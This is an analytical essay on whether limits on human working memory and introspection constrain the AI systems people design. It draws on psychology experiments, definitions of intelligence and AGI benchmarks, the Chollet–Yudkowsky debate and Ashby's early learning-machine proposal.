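# Human and Non-Human Models of Intelligence in AI Research, and Whether Human Cognitive Limits Restrict What People Can Build

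## Human cognitive limits and the argument built on them

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers try to build machines that can do things people use intelligence to do, such as playing chess, proving theorems or holding a conversation. They have always had the human mind as an example, and much of their early work copied it. Some people worry that this approach limits AI. Humans can keep only a few things in mind at once and know surprisingly little about how their own thinking works, so perhaps the machines they design can be no better. Others answer that human intelligence is one kind among many, and that people have long built things that outperform them, often by setting up a process of search or learning and letting it run.

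The dispute is partly about psychology and partly about engineering. The psychology is easier to check because experimenters have been measuring the relevant limits since the 1950s.

### The argument, step by step

The argument has no single author. People have stated parts of it in different places and for different purposes. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. People can design only mechanisms whose parts they can hold in mind together.
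2. Working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold and manipulate at one moment, has room for about four items.
3. AI researchers take their picture of what a mind is largely from their own.
4. Introspection, which means finding out about one's own mental processes by attending to them and reporting them, reveals little of how those processes work.
5. So the systems that AI researchers design are limited too.

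The idea that people can design only what they can hold in mind appears almost word for word in *The Working Memory Hypothesis re: Intellectual Progress*, a draft by the forum writer Raemon about what holds back a field of research. Raemon reasons that people make new concepts by combining old ones, and must hold all the old ones in mind at once, so an idea with 30 parts is out of reach until someone finds a way to see it as having fewer. Raemon offers no data, but predicts that people can build only theories that require them to hold four to ten things in mind at a time, and admits that the ten is a guess at how much writing things down can help.

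Early AI researchers put great weight on subgoals, the intermediate targets into which a person breaks a large task. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) traces that emphasis to the example of human problem-solving. Thomas Griffiths, who works in both psychology and computer science at Princeton, thinks intelligence does not require breaking problems into parts, although people do this so naturally that it can seem essential.

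The conclusion has a strong and a weak version, and much confusion comes from switching between them. The strong version is that people cannot design a system whose abilities exceed their own cognitive capacity. In 1952, the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby answered a critic who held that a machine can do no more than its designer, and the AI researcher François Chollet has said something close to the strong version about a single human brain. The weak version is that human cognitive limits bias or slow the search for designs but do not restrict what the designs can do.

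The strong and weak claims have to be tested with different evidence. A single machine that people designed and that is superhuman, meaning better than the best people at a stated task, is evidence against the strong claim, at least for that task. It has no bearing on the weak claim, which has to be tested by looking at the history of research to see whether people overlooked good designs, or came to them late, because they were looking for something that resembled themselves.

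### How much a person can hold in mind

The number most people have heard for human cognitive limits, seven, comes from *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956), a Harvard psychologist's lecture that covers several quite different experiments. In one set, listeners heard a tone and identified it by number. They never confused two or three tones, but with five or more they often made mistakes. A bit is the information a person needs to choose between two equally likely options. Miller put the listeners' capacity at about 2.5 bits, enough to tell about six tones apart.

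Other experiments measured memory span, the longest list a person can repeat back immediately. Miller had expected the amount of information to set this limit as well. Seven decimal digits carry about 23 bits, and a word drawn at random from a thousand carries about 10, so people should have managed two or three such words, but they managed about five. The number of chunks stayed roughly constant. A chunk is several pieces of information that a person has learned as one unit and that take up one place in working memory.

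The distinction matters because chunks can grow. Miller describes how the psychologist Sidney Smith trained himself to group binary digits and rename each group, so that 101 became 5 and 100 became 4. Smith could then repeat about 40 binary digits, compared with about nine for untrained people. Miller cared more about this technique than about the number seven, which he suspected was a coincidence.

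Later estimates of the number were lower. Nelson Cowan, a psychologist at the University of Missouri, argued in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2000) that a span of seven reflects both a real storage limit and the help people get from rehearsing a list under their breath and grouping its items. He gathered studies in which experimenters had blocked such help, for example by making people repeat one word while they tried to memorise others. The average across these studies was three to five chunks, and individuals ranged from two to six. Miller took the revision well, and in an email he recalled the economist Herbert Simon's verdict that he had "the right idea, but the wrong number" (reproduced in Cowan, 2015, *George Miller's magical number of immediate memory in retrospect*).

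Designing a machine takes more than remembering four words. A designer has to understand how parts affect one another, and the psychologist Graeme Halford and his colleagues tested something closer to that ability in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). They asked people to interpret statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on another. For example, a drug might help the young and harm the old. In a three-way interaction, that difference also depends on a third variable, such as the dose. Interactions suit this kind of test because a person cannot easily split them up and deal with one variable at a time, since the effect of each variable depends on the others.

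*How much information is too much information?* (University of Queensland, 2005) reports an experiment in which 30 academics had to complete descriptions of bar graphs so that they matched the graphs. Accuracy and speed both fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and on a five-way interaction the academics did no better than chance. "Everything fell apart and I had to go back", one said of the four-way problems. Thirty people and one kind of puzzle provide limited evidence for a general law. But the result fits developmental findings, summarised in *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric*, that most two-year-olds can relate two things in a single decision, most five-year-olds three, and young adults four.

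Halford also observed that when a task exceeds the limit, some people stop, while others switch to a simpler version that leaves out some variables, and then decide wrongly. The switch is the more interesting failure for the argument about AI, because a researcher who makes it still produces a design, but for a simpler problem than the real one. This is what we would expect if the weak claim were true.

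Psychologists still disagree about what the figure of four represents. Some think working memory has a fixed number of slots, while others think it is a resource that people can spread over many items until each gets too little. Cowan treats the question as open. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, compared a four-unit model with an older seven-unit one in five experiments. In one task, long and brief presentations gave closely correlated capacity estimates with the same average, which suggests that viewing time, a suspected cause, does not explain the discrepancy between the models. *Limitless capacity* rejects the idea that short-term memory is a store of fixed size.

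Oberauer's *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings* (2019) is the revision with the most bearing on design. Participants learned word lists of varying length and then had to recall one word that the experimenter picked at random. They made more errors on longer lists, but their wrong answers were mostly other words from the same list and rarely words from outside it. They remembered which words they had seen but lost track of where each one belonged. If Oberauer is right, the limit applies to temporary links between items rather than to the items themselves. Because a mechanism is largely a set of links, this would make the premise about working memory somewhat stronger for a designer than the number four alone suggests.

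### What people can see of their own thinking

The argument also depends on people being poor observers of their own minds. If researchers could accurately observe how they think, they could at least copy the process faithfully, whatever its limits.

The classic evidence is Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, the two psychologists posed as consumer researchers, laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was best. People picked the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. None mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly all denied that it had affected their choice when the interviewer raised it directly.

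In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later named examples of products. Learning the pair "ocean-moon" made students more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent, and across eight such cues the frequency of the target answer doubled from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs well but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it.

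Nisbett and Wilson also retell an experiment from 1931 that is closer to what inventors do. The psychologist Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. The solution people found hard was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier wandered past and set a cord in motion, and they typically had the answer within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third credited the hint, even under persistent questioning. One participant, a psychology professor, reported that the solution had come with an image of monkeys swinging from trees. Some people saw a useless hint before the real one, and all of them said the useless one had helped.

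In Nisbett and Wilson's view, people explain their choices by using a theory about what would plausibly cause such a choice, not by observing the cause through introspection. Their explanations are right whenever the theory happens to be. The best support for this view is that outsiders who only read a description of an experiment gave much the same explanations as the people who had taken part.

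Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge several weaknesses in their evidence. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Position may have been only one cause of the choice of stockings, in which case people who cited something else were not entirely mistaken. The studies also do not show that people could never report accurately, for instance if they were coached or interrupted mid-thought. Critics soon added that some of the statistics were unsuitable, and that since people plainly have some access to their own processes, the useful question is when they have it. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophy journal article, objects that the stocking study tests whether people know the causes of their decision, not whether they can introspect on the process of deciding.

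That last objection seems fair as a point about introspection, but it helps an AI researcher less than it might appear to. Someone who wants to rebuild a mental process needs to know what caused its outcome, and the participants were wrong about the causes.

A more awkward problem for the argument as a whole is that its two psychological premises are in tension. Nisbett and Wilson quote mathematicians whose best ideas came to them without warning; Henri Poincaré had one while stepping onto a bus, unaware of any thoughts leading up to it. If much of invention happens unconsciously, a limit on what people can consciously hold in mind does not obviously limit what they can invent. Cowan places the four-chunk limit in the focus of attention and assumes that no other mental faculty has a limit of this kind. But he also holds that to form a new chunk on the spot, a person must have all its pieces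 in attention together, so Raemon's premise keeps some support, though it is less secure than the precise figure of four suggests.

### Chunks, notebooks and colleagues

Nobody designs anything complicated by holding it all in mind. People have ways around the limit on how much they can hold in mind, and the psychologists who measured that limit described some of these methods alongside their measurements.

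Chunking is the one that works within one person's mind. An established chunk takes up one place however large it has become, so Cowan sees no limit in theory to the size of chunks, provided that they grow gradually. He cites chess studies in which experts held larger chunks than other players, but not more of them. Raemon applies this to research, arguing that a concept with five parts fills five places when someone first meets it but only one once they know it well, and that much of what a healthy field does is explain its ideas well enough for that to happen. The draft's example is Bell Labs, where a specialist could walk down the hall and ask the person who had invented something how it worked.

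Chunking hides the relations between the variables it combines. *Planning Following Stroke*, a paper that applies Halford's ideas to brain injury, uses the example of velocity, which is distance divided by time and so relates three variables. A driver reads it off a dial as one. That is enough for keeping to a speed limit, but the driver cannot tell from the dial how velocity would change if the journey took longer. The same paper describes segmentation, which means cutting a task into steps small enough to handle one after another.

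People can also use aids outside the head. Laboratory tests of memory forbid these aids and tell people how much to remember, but *Regulating Memory Use* points out that in most everyday tasks people can decide how much to keep in memory. A designer with a notebook can make that choice. Writing also preserves results after the people who found them die, and division of labour lets each person specialise. Griffiths sees modern corporations and scientific journals as applications of the same principles. No scientist has first-hand experience of all the experiments in a field, and most technologies combine improvements by people who never met.

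In Griffiths's model of how a group can know more than its members do, each person believes just one hypothesis. When new evidence arrives, the next generation prefers to learn from people whose hypotheses explain it better. Statisticians run the same procedure on computers and call it a particle filter. After each round, the share of people who hold a hypothesis approximates the probability that a perfect reasoner would give it based on all the evidence so far. The population as a whole comes close to weighing the alternatives and calculating their probabilities, though no individual does either. Real scientific communities are messier, but the model shows that a limit on each member need not apply to the group.

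This seriously weakens the inference from one person's working memory to what a research field can build, though part of the argument survives. Notebooks and colleagues help most when people can divide a problem into pieces that interact little. When everything depends on everything else, as in Halford's five-way puzzles, somebody has to decide where to divide the problem, and relations between the pieces are easy to miss. Researchers will therefore tend to find designs whose parts interact little. This is a bias in the search, possibly a large one, but it doesn't amount to a limit on what they can build.

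### Intelligence shaped by shortage

Griffiths argues that the limits described above as defects made human intelligence what it is. He names three: people have limited time, they have only one brain to compute with, and they cannot copy its contents into another person's brain.

People have limited time, so they must learn from little data. A person has well under a million hours of experience to learn from, and must learn some things, such as how to recognise a tiger, without thousands of tries. People manage this because they start with strong inductive biases, which are all the influences on a learner's conclusions other than the data. A machine can often be given more data instead. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was trained on more than 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text. Griffiths calculates that a person would have to speak nonstop for over 5,000 years to say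 as much.

When computation is limited, the effort of thinking matters. In the textbook account, a rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. This account leaves out the effort of working out which action that is. Griffiths prefers a standard called rational metareasoning, under which the agent also chooses what to compute. It picks the computation *c* that maximises *U(c)* − cost(*c*), where *U(c)* is the expected utility of the action that looks best after *c*, and cost(*c*) represents the effort of carrying out *c*. For an agent with little computing power, the best choice will often be a shortcut that sometimes goes wrong. Subgoals are one such shortcut. An agent with enough computing power could plan all the way to the end without them. Griffiths suggests that this is why expert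 Go players have found some moves by AI systems alien, because the moves served no intermediate aim that a person could recognise.

Limited communication explains why humans teach and use language, which both convey part of what one person knows to another. Machines can directly transfer what they have learned to each other, so they may need neither.

In an earlier talk, *Humans* (2019), Griffiths applied this to the chess matches between Garry Kasparov and the computer Deep Blue. Kasparov could consider perhaps three moves a second, using about as much power as a light bulb. Deep Blue considered vastly more, yet Kasparov still won some games. Griffiths also doubted that more data and computation would give machines the generality of human intelligence. That doubt now looks weaker than the rest of the talk, given how wide a range of tasks language models can handle.

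Griffiths's thesis is an argument about what kinds of problem minds face, and no experiment tests it directly. It allows for exceptions, such as a space probe with little power and a slow link to Earth, which faces limits much like a person's and might end up thinking in a similar way. If the thesis is broadly right, it explains how researchers could mistake the habits of a small brain for the essence of intelligence, which supports the weak claim. But it also implies that a machine without human limits faces different problems and may solve them by different means, so the size of its designer's working memory is a poor guide to what the machine can do.

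### Four questions to ask of any system

Whether people have built something beyond their own capacity depends on the particular system, and on who or what did which part of the work. Four questions help to sort this out:

- Could the designers do the task themselves?
- What did they supply?
- What did the process supply, whether it was search, selection or learning?
- Can anyone explain the result?

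Griffiths's example of the Rubik's cube is a small test of the argument. The fastest human solvers need around 50 moves and rely on anything from a few dozen to a few hundred memorised sequences. Researchers have used computers to prove that any scrambled cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, so the shortest solutions are beyond what the best people can do unaided. The designers supplied the rules of the puzzle and some careful mathematics to shrink the search, which then found the short solutions without anyone having to hold them in mind. Anybody can check a given solution by turning the cube, but explaining the solutions is harder. Griffiths says that the shortest paths have little underlying structure and amount to a gigantic lookup table, while a human method fits in a short booklet.

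## Defining intelligence by human abilities or without them

If Griffiths is right that human intelligence is an adaptation to short lives, small brains and slow communication, AI researchers have to decide whether that is the kind of intelligence they want to build. They make this decision most openly when they define intelligence, because the definition determines what they measure and count as progress. Some definitions are based on the human mind, which fits the complaint that researchers model machines on themselves, though the researchers who prefer these definitions have reasons for doing so. Other definitions don't refer to people at all.

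### Tests built around human abilities

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argues for measuring machines against people. He criticizes benchmarks, the sets of problems on which researchers compare AI systems, because a high score shows only that a system has a particular skill. Developers can produce a strong chess player by writing their own knowledge of the game into a program or by training a system on millions of games, but the result can do nothing else. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much practice it had. If two systems become equally good at an equally unfamiliar task, the one that started with less knowledge and practised less is more intelligent.

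A fair comparison on these terms requires both sides to start with the same knowledge. Nobody can remove what a person already knows, so Chollet limits his test to what people are born knowing or learn very early: that objects persist and hold together, that some things pursue goals, and that one group can be larger than another, along with some simple geometry. Language and book learning do not help with his puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). The solver sees a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid.

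Chollet also thinks that any test must cover some range of tasks, and that the human range is the only one researchers know how to judge. He recognizes that this is only part of the range of possible tasks. For example, people who look at a scatter of dots can quickly draw a nearly shortest route through all of them. But when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the crude rule of always going to the farthest remaining dot. The two tasks look almost the same, but people have presumably had far more use for short routes.

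The latest version of his test, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, every leading model it tested scored below 1%, R&D World reported. Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation had also let about 500 members of the public play and counted how many actions a typical successful player took on each level. In one run, Astra took fewer actions than that player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected this measure to keep distinguishing people from machines.

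Memory explains much of the difference between the scores of 62.7% and 99.9%. In the standard set-up, Astra kept only the notes it chose to carry forward. In the other, it also kept its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. The comparison with people also depends on what is measured. Astra needed fewer actions to learn than people did, but its 99.9% run cost almost $19,000, while ARC Prize estimates that a player's brain uses less than a tenth of a cent's worth of electricity per game. ARC Prize does not call Astra a general intelligence because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules. Systems have also nearly mastered the previous version, ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry in the foundation's 2026 contest scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier.

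Researchers can use a human-centred test without building a human-like machine, which weakens the complaint that they model machines on themselves. For example, Chollet's puzzles rely on knowledge that a small child has, but a language model can solve them even though its history is very different from a child's.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the human pattern more literally. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with abilities as broad as a person's, but people disagree about what would qualify. Hendrycks and colleagues define it as AI whose thinking is at least as broad and as skilled as that of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built over decades by giving people many tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people did well. *The Rise and Fall of G in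 AGI* (2026) points out that most discussion of general intelligence in AI had ignored this work. Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities from the theory and made each worth ten points.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
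| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The working memory tasks include putting a short list of nonsense words into alphabetical order, comparing two short sequences of notes, and answering questions about a film. GPT-5 earned full marks for text, none for sound, one point out of four for images, and one out of two for combining the senses. Long-term storage means learning something today and still knowing it next week, and neither model could do it.

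In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models, so the published scores don't cover GPT-6 Astra. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) rescored the same results. The total depends heavily on how the scores are combined. Adding them lets strength in mathematics make up for having no long-term memory. Multiplying them would give both models a total of zero, because neither has any long-term storage. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a model could score 90% and still be severely limited by amnesia, and they advise reporting all ten scores.

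*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, credits the framework with a clear reference point but criticises it for not stating whether a model may wait for a prompt or must act on its own initiative.

Applying human categories to machines raises deeper problems. The theory groups abilities that vary together among people, but they may not vary together among machines. GPT-5 can handle much longer texts than GPT-4, and although this resembles better working memory, the improvement appears in the reading score. Both models earned full marks for text under working memory. The scale also stops at the level of a well-educated adult, so a system that can solve school calculus problems and one that can prove theorems no mathematician has been able to prove would both get the full ten points for mathematics.

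Hendrycks and colleagues also call some of the ways models work around their weaknesses "contortions" that create a false impression of generality. Their examples are looking facts up with a search tool and keeping a whole project in the model's working text because it can't learn the project permanently. They have a practical reason for this view, since long texts take a lot of computation to process and eventually exceed the model's length limit. Still, people work around their own four-item limit on working memory with notebooks and colleagues, and few people would treat that as evidence against human intelligence.

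Human-centred scores steer research. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* assesses whether each ability on which the models lost points needs ordinary engineering, a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models, or a change as large as the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A laboratory that followed such a list would work on long-term memory and vision, and might neglect abilities that the list omits because people lack them. That would be the kind of bias the weak claim describes.

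### Minds that need not resemble ours

*The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* (1984), by the philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman, describes a space of possible systems with many breaks in it. Sloman rejected both a single boundary between things with and without minds and a smooth scale from thermostats up to people. For example, a thermostat's internal state can only move up and down, while some other systems can build new structures, such as plans. He wanted researchers to survey what animals, people and machines can do, and then work out which mechanisms make each ability possible. Humans occupy one small region of this space. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has since placed language models elsewhere in it, as the first non-animal minds people have met.

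Sloman offered a map without a measure. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter supplied a measure in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and they turn this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ,π)

The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent, which can be anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions.
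- μ is an environment, such as a game or a simulated world. The sum Σ runs over every environment that a computer program could produce, provided that the total reward in it never exceeds 1.
- V(μ,π) is the total reward that the agent collects in that environment on average, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
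- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so simple environments count most.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence, the weighted total.

Suppose only two environments existed, A and B. The shortest program for A is 3 bits long, so A has a weight of 1/8, and the shortest program for B is 5 bits long, so B has a weight of 1/32. (Real programs would be far longer.) Agent P earns 0.9 in A and 0.2 in B, for a score of 0.9/8 + 0.2/32, or about 0.119. Agent Q earns 0.5 in A and a perfect 1 in B, for a score of 0.5/8 + 1/32, or about 0.094. Q has the higher plain average, but P has the higher universal intelligence because it does better in the simpler environment, which has more weight.

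One objection is that nobody can calculate the score. There are infinitely many environments, and no program can find K, the length of the shortest program that describes an environment, for all of them. To know that a program is the shortest, you would have to rule out every shorter one, including those that may never finish running. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will finish. Legg and Hutter accept that their definition needs practical work before anyone could base a test on it.

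The other objection is that the scores depend on the reference machine, the computer or programming language used to write the programs. A program that is short in one language may be long in another. If a second language takes 5 bits for A and 3 for B, P's score falls to about 0.053 and Q's rises to about 0.141, so Q is now the more intelligent agent, although neither has changed. The usual defence is that program lengths in two languages can differ by no more than the length of a translator between them, which is the same for every environment. But the weights are powers of two, so even a 20-bit translator could change a weight by a factor of about a million. Jan Leike and Hutter himself concluded in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that the measure is entirely subjective.

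People have to choose the language, and they tend to choose one that gives short descriptions of things they find simple. This is a serious problem for a definition whose main attraction was that it did not depend on humans. The formula is still useful as a statement of what general ability could mean without a human example, but it cannot settle whether one real system is more intelligent than another.

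### Whether human intelligence is general

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence has many dimensions. He therefore rejects the common picture of a ladder that rises from mice to chimpanzees to humans and eventually to AI. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do, and a pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than anyone. Kelly concludes that the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He also thinks human minds are specialised rather than general-purpose and occupy one corner of a large space of possible minds. He expects engineers who design new types of mind to face trade-offs between dimensions, as evolution did.

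Kelly's observation about dimensions seems right, but his conclusion doesn't follow from it. A system that was better than people on every dimension would be smarter than humans, even if intelligence can't be measured on a single scale. The trade-offs also apply most strictly when resources are fixed, as they are for a brain limited by the size of the skull, and less strictly when a company can add more computers.

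In his essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), Chollet wrote that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence." He tried to support this claim mathematically by citing the no-free-lunch theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. He also argued that a human brain cannot design an intelligence greater than its own.

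Three coin flips, which can come out in eight ways, illustrate the theorem. If all eight are equally likely and the first two flips are heads, two sequences remain, one ending in heads and the other in tails. Any rule for guessing the third flip is therefore right half the time. The same is true after a thousand heads in a row, if every sequence of a thousand and one flips was equally likely at the start.

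Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He accepts the theorem but thinks it has little to do with the real world, where the future usually resembles the past. Some ways of learning do well in many more worlds of that kind than others do. His example is Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for predicting a coin of unknown bias. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule puts the probability of heads on the next flip at (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2). This gives 1/2 before any flips, 5/6 after four heads and no tails, and 151/227, or about 0.67, after 150 heads and 75 tails.

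The rule has a place on a ladder of predictors that Yudkowsky arranges from less to more general:

- A predictor that always gives heads a probability of 0.73 is perfect for a coin with exactly that bias. It never learns anything about other coins.
- Laplace's rule nearly matches it on that coin after a couple of hundred flips (with 146 heads and 54 tails, it gives 147/202, or about 0.73), and it also learns the bias of any other coin.
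- A person can see that heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails is a repeating pattern. Laplace's rule only ever learns that a third of the flips are heads.
- Solomonoff induction is an ideal method that considers every program that could have produced the sequence and gives shorter programs more weight. It would eventually find any pattern that a short program can generate, but nobody can run it, because it is uncomputable.

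More general predictors lose some accuracy to narrower ones in the cases the narrower ones are built for, but the loss is small. If the coin turns out to be fair, Laplace's rule soon gives probabilities close to 1/2, so it predicts only slightly worse than someone who knew from the start that the coin was fair. Human intelligence is specialised in that it depends on a world with regularities, but by this standard it is still much more general than an octopus's. Yudkowsky uses this difference to explain why people have walked on the Moon and octopuses have not.

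Yudkowsky's reply refutes the argument from the theorem, because that argument has to treat all possible worlds as equally likely and there is no reason to do so. However, the ladder is informal, and his examples do not show how far people are from its top. Chollet's longest-route puzzle suggests that human learning does badly on some quite ordinary problems.

### Aiming for adaptability instead

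*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) made the argument again nine years after Chollet's essay. One of the four researchers who wrote it is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks on which most current AI runs. They think people feel that their intelligence is general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. For example, they say that Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best chess player in history, is good at chess only by comparison with other people. Programmers can now write, without much difficulty, a program that plays far better than he does.

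Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had already objected that this confuses general with universal intelligence. Hassabis considers a brain general because, like any computer, it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has enough of these, and that people with limited memory, time and attention can manage only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

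Much of this disagreement is about definitions. Hassabis describes what a mind could do without limits, while his critics describe what it does within them. Both positions count against the strong claim that people cannot design anything that exceeds their own cognitive capacity. If Hassabis is right, people mainly lack speed and storage, and engineers know how to build machines with more of both. If Goldfeder and colleagues are right, people are poor at many tasks, but they have already built machines that beat them at one of these, chess.

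Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to give up AGI as a goal. They judge definitions of it by whether the goal is possible, whether the definition is consistent and whether anyone can measure progress, and they reject all the well-known candidates. They think Hendrycks and colleagues are inconsistent in calling a human profile of abilities general. They consider Legg and Hutter's measure unachievable because no system with finite resources could do well in every computable environment. They also cite the no-free-lunch theorem, but this argument is weaker because the theorem doesn't apply directly to Legg and Hutter's formula, which gives simple environments more weight.

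In place of AGI, they propose superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system would have it if it could adapt to outperform people at any task they can do and to perform useful tasks they can't. They measure it by how fast a system learns something new. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's definition, but they reject his human benchmark. Systems that improve by playing against themselves or by searching in simulation can pass human performance without imitating it, and a test tied to the human level would then stop being informative.

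The definition that Goldfeder and colleagues propose still depends partly on people. Half of it is about exceeding humans. The other half depends on which tasks are useful, and they leave that judgment to others. Speed of learning is also hard to compare fairly between systems that start with different knowledge, the problem that led Chollet to turn to human prior knowledge.

Goldfeder and colleagues' preference for specialists has some support. AlphaFold, which DeepMind built specifically to predict protein shapes, was far more accurate than earlier methods, and they doubt that one system could be best at both that task and folding laundry. Their argument that language models are unsuited to long tasks is weaker. A language model writes one piece of text after another, and they think its errors compound. If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong, 100 steps will all be correct only about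 37% of the time. But this calculation assumes that the model never notices a mistake. When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra write its own tools, the model wrote one that checked its predictions against what happened in the game.

### One intelligence or many

The question of whether intelligence is one thing underlies these disputes. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) distinguishes two answers. Realists believe that all intelligent systems have a single capacity to some degree, so they can be ranked. Pluralists believe that there are many capacities, each tied to a particular kind of creature and its surroundings, and that no common scale exists.

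Desert ants find their way home by tracking how far and in which direction they have walked. This works well in a featureless desert but would fail in a forest, where landmarks are more useful. A realist would say that ants and people solve the same problem, finding a good path, in different ways. A pluralist would say that "finding a good path" is a human description, and that ants and people never had the same problem.

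The division between realists and pluralists is separate from the choice between human and non-human models. Legg and Hutter are realists who defined intelligence without reference to people, and Kelly, a pluralist, moved similarly far from the human example. Few researchers are consistently realist or pluralist, so Oldenburg and colleagues treat the two views as ends of a spectrum. Chollet, for example, denied that general intelligence exists but then designed a test that they list as realist because it combines many puzzles into one score.

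Realists tend to build one large model for everything and to combine results from law, medicine and mathematics into a single ranking. Pluralists prefer a separate model and test for each ability, such as reasoning about what other people believe. When a model fails, a realist looks for a missing part or asks for more training, while a pluralist suspects that the machine works too differently from a person for more training to help.

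Realists and pluralists can also draw opposite conclusions from the same graph. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow, which realists have taken as a sign of emerging general intelligence. Pluralists suspect that the scoring makes gradual improvement look sudden. For example, if a test gives credit only for a perfect five-digit answer, a model that gets each digit right half the time will score about 3%, while a larger model that gets each digit right 90% of the time will score about 59%.

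Oldenburg and colleagues' main example of opposed readings contrasts a 2023 paper, in which Microsoft researchers saw early signs of AGI in GPT-4, with a 2021 essay by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. Mitchell quoted a remark that this sort of reasoning is like counting the first monkey to climb a tree as progress towards the Moon. The pairing isn't ideal, since Mitchell wrote two years before GPT-4 came out and so had different evidence.

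Oldenburg and colleagues concede that if pluralists count every strategy that works in its own surroundings as intelligent, then every surviving species qualifies and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest that pluralists instead ask more specific questions, such as how dangerous a system is to others.

The disagreement extends to AI safety research and regulation. Realists worry most about a system that surpasses people at everything, and they favour rules triggered by how capable a model is. Pluralists worry more about specific harms in specific settings, such as biased decisions in criminal justice. They favour rules for each use, and Oldenburg and colleagues give the European Union's AI Act as an example.

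## Ashby's selecting machine and a circuit designed by evolution

We can compare a machine with its designer at one task even if realists and pluralists never agree on whether people and machines belong on a single scale. In 1952, W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and a leading figure in cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), made that comparison for chess.

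### Better judgement than the designer's

The idea that a chess program might beat its author was already familiar. Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) mentioned the possibility and added that an irritated author could easily make the program play worse. At a conference on cybernetics, Ashby asked the harder question of whether a machine could come to judge positions better than its designer did. He set aside machines that win only by doing more work. For example, a designer who can think three moves ahead might build a machine that looks six moves ahead but has only the judgement its designer gave it.

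Ashby proposed a game-playing machine that would make up its rules of play at random, keep the rules that led to wins and drop those that led to losses. The designer would not have to know which rules were good.

Two engineers in the room, Julian Bigelow and Jerome Wiesner, objected, mainly on the grounds that randomness adds no information. Random numbers have nothing to do with chess, so if a machine that starts from them ends up with good rules, it seems the designer must have built in that quality elsewhere, perhaps in the range of rules the machine could draw or in its way of choosing among them.

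The objection is right about the random numbers. A machine that tried the same rules in alphabetical order would also find the good ones, and randomness is just a convenient way to produce candidates the designer hasn't thought of. But the results of the games do carry information about chess, at most one bit each if every game ends in a win or a loss. Picking the best of 1,024 rules would therefore take at least ten results, and probably many more, because a bad rule can win by luck. The designer doesn't need to know beforehand what the machine learns from these results.

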